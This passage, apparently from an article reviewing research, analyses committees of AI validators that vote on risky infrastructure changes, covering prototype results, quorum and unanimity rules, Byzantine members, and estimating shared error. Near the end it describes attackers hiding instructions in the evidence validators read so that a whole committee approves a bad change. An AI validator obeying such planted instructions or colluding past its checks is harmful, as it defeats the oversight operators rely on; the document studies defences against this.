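4. The control system combines the votes using thresholds that depend on how much the change could affect and how hard it would be to undo. Some roles can veto a change alone.
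5. A separate gate checks the signatures and the rule, then carries out the change.

He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 scenarios involving databases, access rights and Kubernetes, which is software for managing clusters of computers. A single validator approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, and the panel approved 0.3%. The median review time ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the level of risk.

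Voting alone probably does not explain such a large improvement. Suppose every panel member misses 18.5% of unsafe changes, like the single validator, and all of them must approve. Under the formula from Prifti and colleagues, a panel of any size misses at least 0.185ρ of unsafe changes. To reach 0.3%, ρ would have to be below about 0.016, which means almost no shared error. It seems more likely that some panel members were much better than the single validator at spotting particular dangers, for instance because their role told them what to look for, and that their vetoes accounted for much of the improvement.

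The safety results also leave out ambiguous scenarios, where models are perhaps most likely to make the same misjudgment. To interpret a low rate of unsafe approvals, readers also need to know how many safe changes the panel refused, since a panel that rejected everything would score 0%.

The design estimates shared error from the correlation between pairs of validators. Without better evidence, it treats the errors of two validators from the same model family as highly correlated or even identical, which is a sensible default. For validators from different families, however, it still relies on correlations between pairs, which He and Yu themselves later warn don't determine how often a whole quorum fails.

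### Unanimous, majority or quorum approval

A designer who cannot change the validators can change the number of approvals required. Prifti and colleagues simulated a committee of five in which some members approve everything. Each honest validator reaches the right verdict 70% of the time. A proposed change needs one approval under the "any" rule, three under "majority", four under "quorum" and five under "unanimous". Under all four rules, a validator can also issue a blocker, which stops the change at once, or a warning, which only withholds approval.

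With the unanimous rule, the simulated committee approved 2.2% of bad changes when three members approved everything, and 14.8% when four did. Both figures are lower than expected if an honest validator is wrong 30% of the time and approves whenever it is wrong. Two honest validators would then both approve 9% of bad changes, and one would approve 30%.

The figures do fit if an honest validator approves only 15% of bad changes, since 0.15² is 2.25%. It would block 70% of bad changes and split its errors evenly, approving 15% and only warning about the other 15%. The same even split also explains a separate simulation of three validators with 50% accuracy. Each would approve 25% of bad changes, so all three would approve the same bad change 1.6% of the time (0.25³), which is the rate Prifti and colleagues report.

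Direct calculation with this split gives the share of bad changes that each rule lets through:

| Members that approve everything | Any (1 of 5) | Majority (3 of 5) | Quorum (4 of 5) | Unanimous (5 of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 9% | 9% | 6.8% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

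The simulation gave 0.8% for "any" with one such member, and with two it gave 2.2% for "majority" and 1.2% for "quorum". These are close enough to the calculated values, given 20,000 random trials per setting.

The low numbers are due as much to the blockers as to the number of approvals required. With two members that approve everything, even the "any" rule stops 97.3% of bad changes, because at least one of the three honest validators usually blocks them. These figures assume that honest validators err independently. If the two honest validators in the fourth row were copies that always gave the same verdict, the unanimous rule would let through 15% of bad changes instead of 2.3%.

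Requiring unanimity also rejects many good changes. If all five validators are honest and each independently approves a good change 70% of the time, they all approve it only 0.7⁵, or 17%, of the time. In He and Yu's terms, a quorum of q = n works only if f and u are both zero. Because blockers override every rule, one member that blocks everything stops all good changes.

Prifti and colleagues defend the blockers by arguing that a wrongly blocked change is visible, while a wrongly approved one may go unnoticed. The system records which validator blocked the change and why, and a person can then decide. This is a reasonable choice for changes to a production database, provided that false alarms are rare enough for people to review them properly.

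### Estimating e and u

The conditions on the quorum are easy to calculate once e and u are known, but e and u are hard to find. He and Yu propose testing each candidate committee on changes whose validity a program or an auditor has already established. The results would typically expire after 30 days, or sooner if anyone changed a model, a prompt or a data source. If they expired before a new test was complete, the system would use a stricter quorum or ask people to decide.

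He and Yu have not yet run such a test. They use made-up numbers to illustrate the method and show how diversity could help. Their example compares two committees of seven, each with one Byzantine member. A committee of seven copies of one model has e = 5 and u = 2, so it would need seven approvals but could count on only four. A mixed committee has e = 2 and u = 1, so a quorum of exactly five works.

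Ruling out rare failures takes very large tests. If a committee stays within e on all 500 bad changes in a test, the true rate of exceeding e could still be as high as 0.6%, by the usual 95% bound. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million bad changes with no failures. An operator that rents models from outside companies also can't inspect the models' training data, and a company may update a model without notice.

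He and Yu's definition of e for a whole class of changes is even stricter, because it covers the worst bad change in the class. A test on sampled changes measures how often the committee fails on typical ones. He and Yu acknowledge that these are different guarantees, and their estimation method supports only the weaker one, which covers typical changes.

The difference matters when someone tries to get a bad change approved. Suppose a committee exceeds its limit on one bad change in a thousand. An attacker who finds that change will submit it. An attacker can also corrupt the evidence that all the validators read, or hide instructions in it. If this fools all nine protocol-compliant members of a committee of ten, e is 9 and the group would need eleven approvals. He and Yu suggest either proving a limit that holds for every change an attacker might choose, or counting the validators an attacker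 could influence as Byzantine. Neither is likely to leave a workable quorum when everyone reads the same corrupted evidence, so the evidence itself needs protection.

### Counting mistaken validators as Byzantine

Byzantine behaviour already includes sincere approval of a bad change, so a designer could simply add e to f and use a standard protocol. The group then needs n ≥ 3(f + e) + 1. He and Yu's conditions are less demanding because mistaken validators don't equivocate. With f = 1 and u = 2, the two approaches compare as follows:

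| e | Validators needed under He and Yu's conditions | Validators needed if mistaken ones count as Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8, with a quorum of 5 | 13, with a quorum of 9 |
| 6 | 11, with a quorum of 8 | 22, with a quorum of 15 |

The table assumes that e stays the same as the group grows, which holds only if the added validators do not share the error. If a third or more of the validators always share it, n can never reach 3(f + e) + 1, however many validators the designer adds.

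The larger group does give some protection against underestimating e. If e turns out to be 7 instead of 6, the group of 11 fails, because seven mistaken approvals and one Byzantine approval reach its quorum of eight. The group of 22 could withstand up to 13 mistaken approvals without a bad change reaching its quorum of 15. Nobody has yet measured e for a real committee, so that margin may justify the larger group when a change is hard to undo.
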